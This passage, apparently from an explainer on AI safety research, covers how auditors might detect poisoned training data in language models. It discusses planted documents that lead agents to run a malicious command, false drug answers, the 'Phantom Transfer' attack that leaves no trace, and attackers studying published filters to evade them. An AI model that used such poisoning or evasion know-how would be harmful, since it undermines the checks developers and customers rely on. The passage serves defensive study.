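Training data is far more useful to an auditor who already has a suspicion. If an auditor had seen one of Hu and colleagues' agents produce the malicious command, a plain text search for the attacker's web address could have found the planted documents that contain it, however few there were. Similarly, an auditor who noticed a cluster of false answers about one drug could narrow the search from billions of documents to those that mention the drug, then check where they came from. Neither search would help with Phantom Transfer, in which no remaining document mentions the target.

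Few people can search a model's training data for poison. Developers can search the data they kept, and anyone can search the data of a fully open model, because its makers publish the training text. They often publish the filtering tools too, which let Graf and colleagues run planted comments through a real pipeline. Graf and colleagues point out that attackers can also study the published filters. Customers of closed models see none of the data. Downloading a model's weights usually doesn't help, because open-weight models often come without their full training data, as *Watch the Weights* (2025) notes.

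A company that fine-tunes such a model has its own fine-tuning data and can check it with a monitor like Lamerton and Roger's, at poisoning rates where the monitor has some chance of working. The company cannot check the pretraining data and has to rely on the original developer for that.
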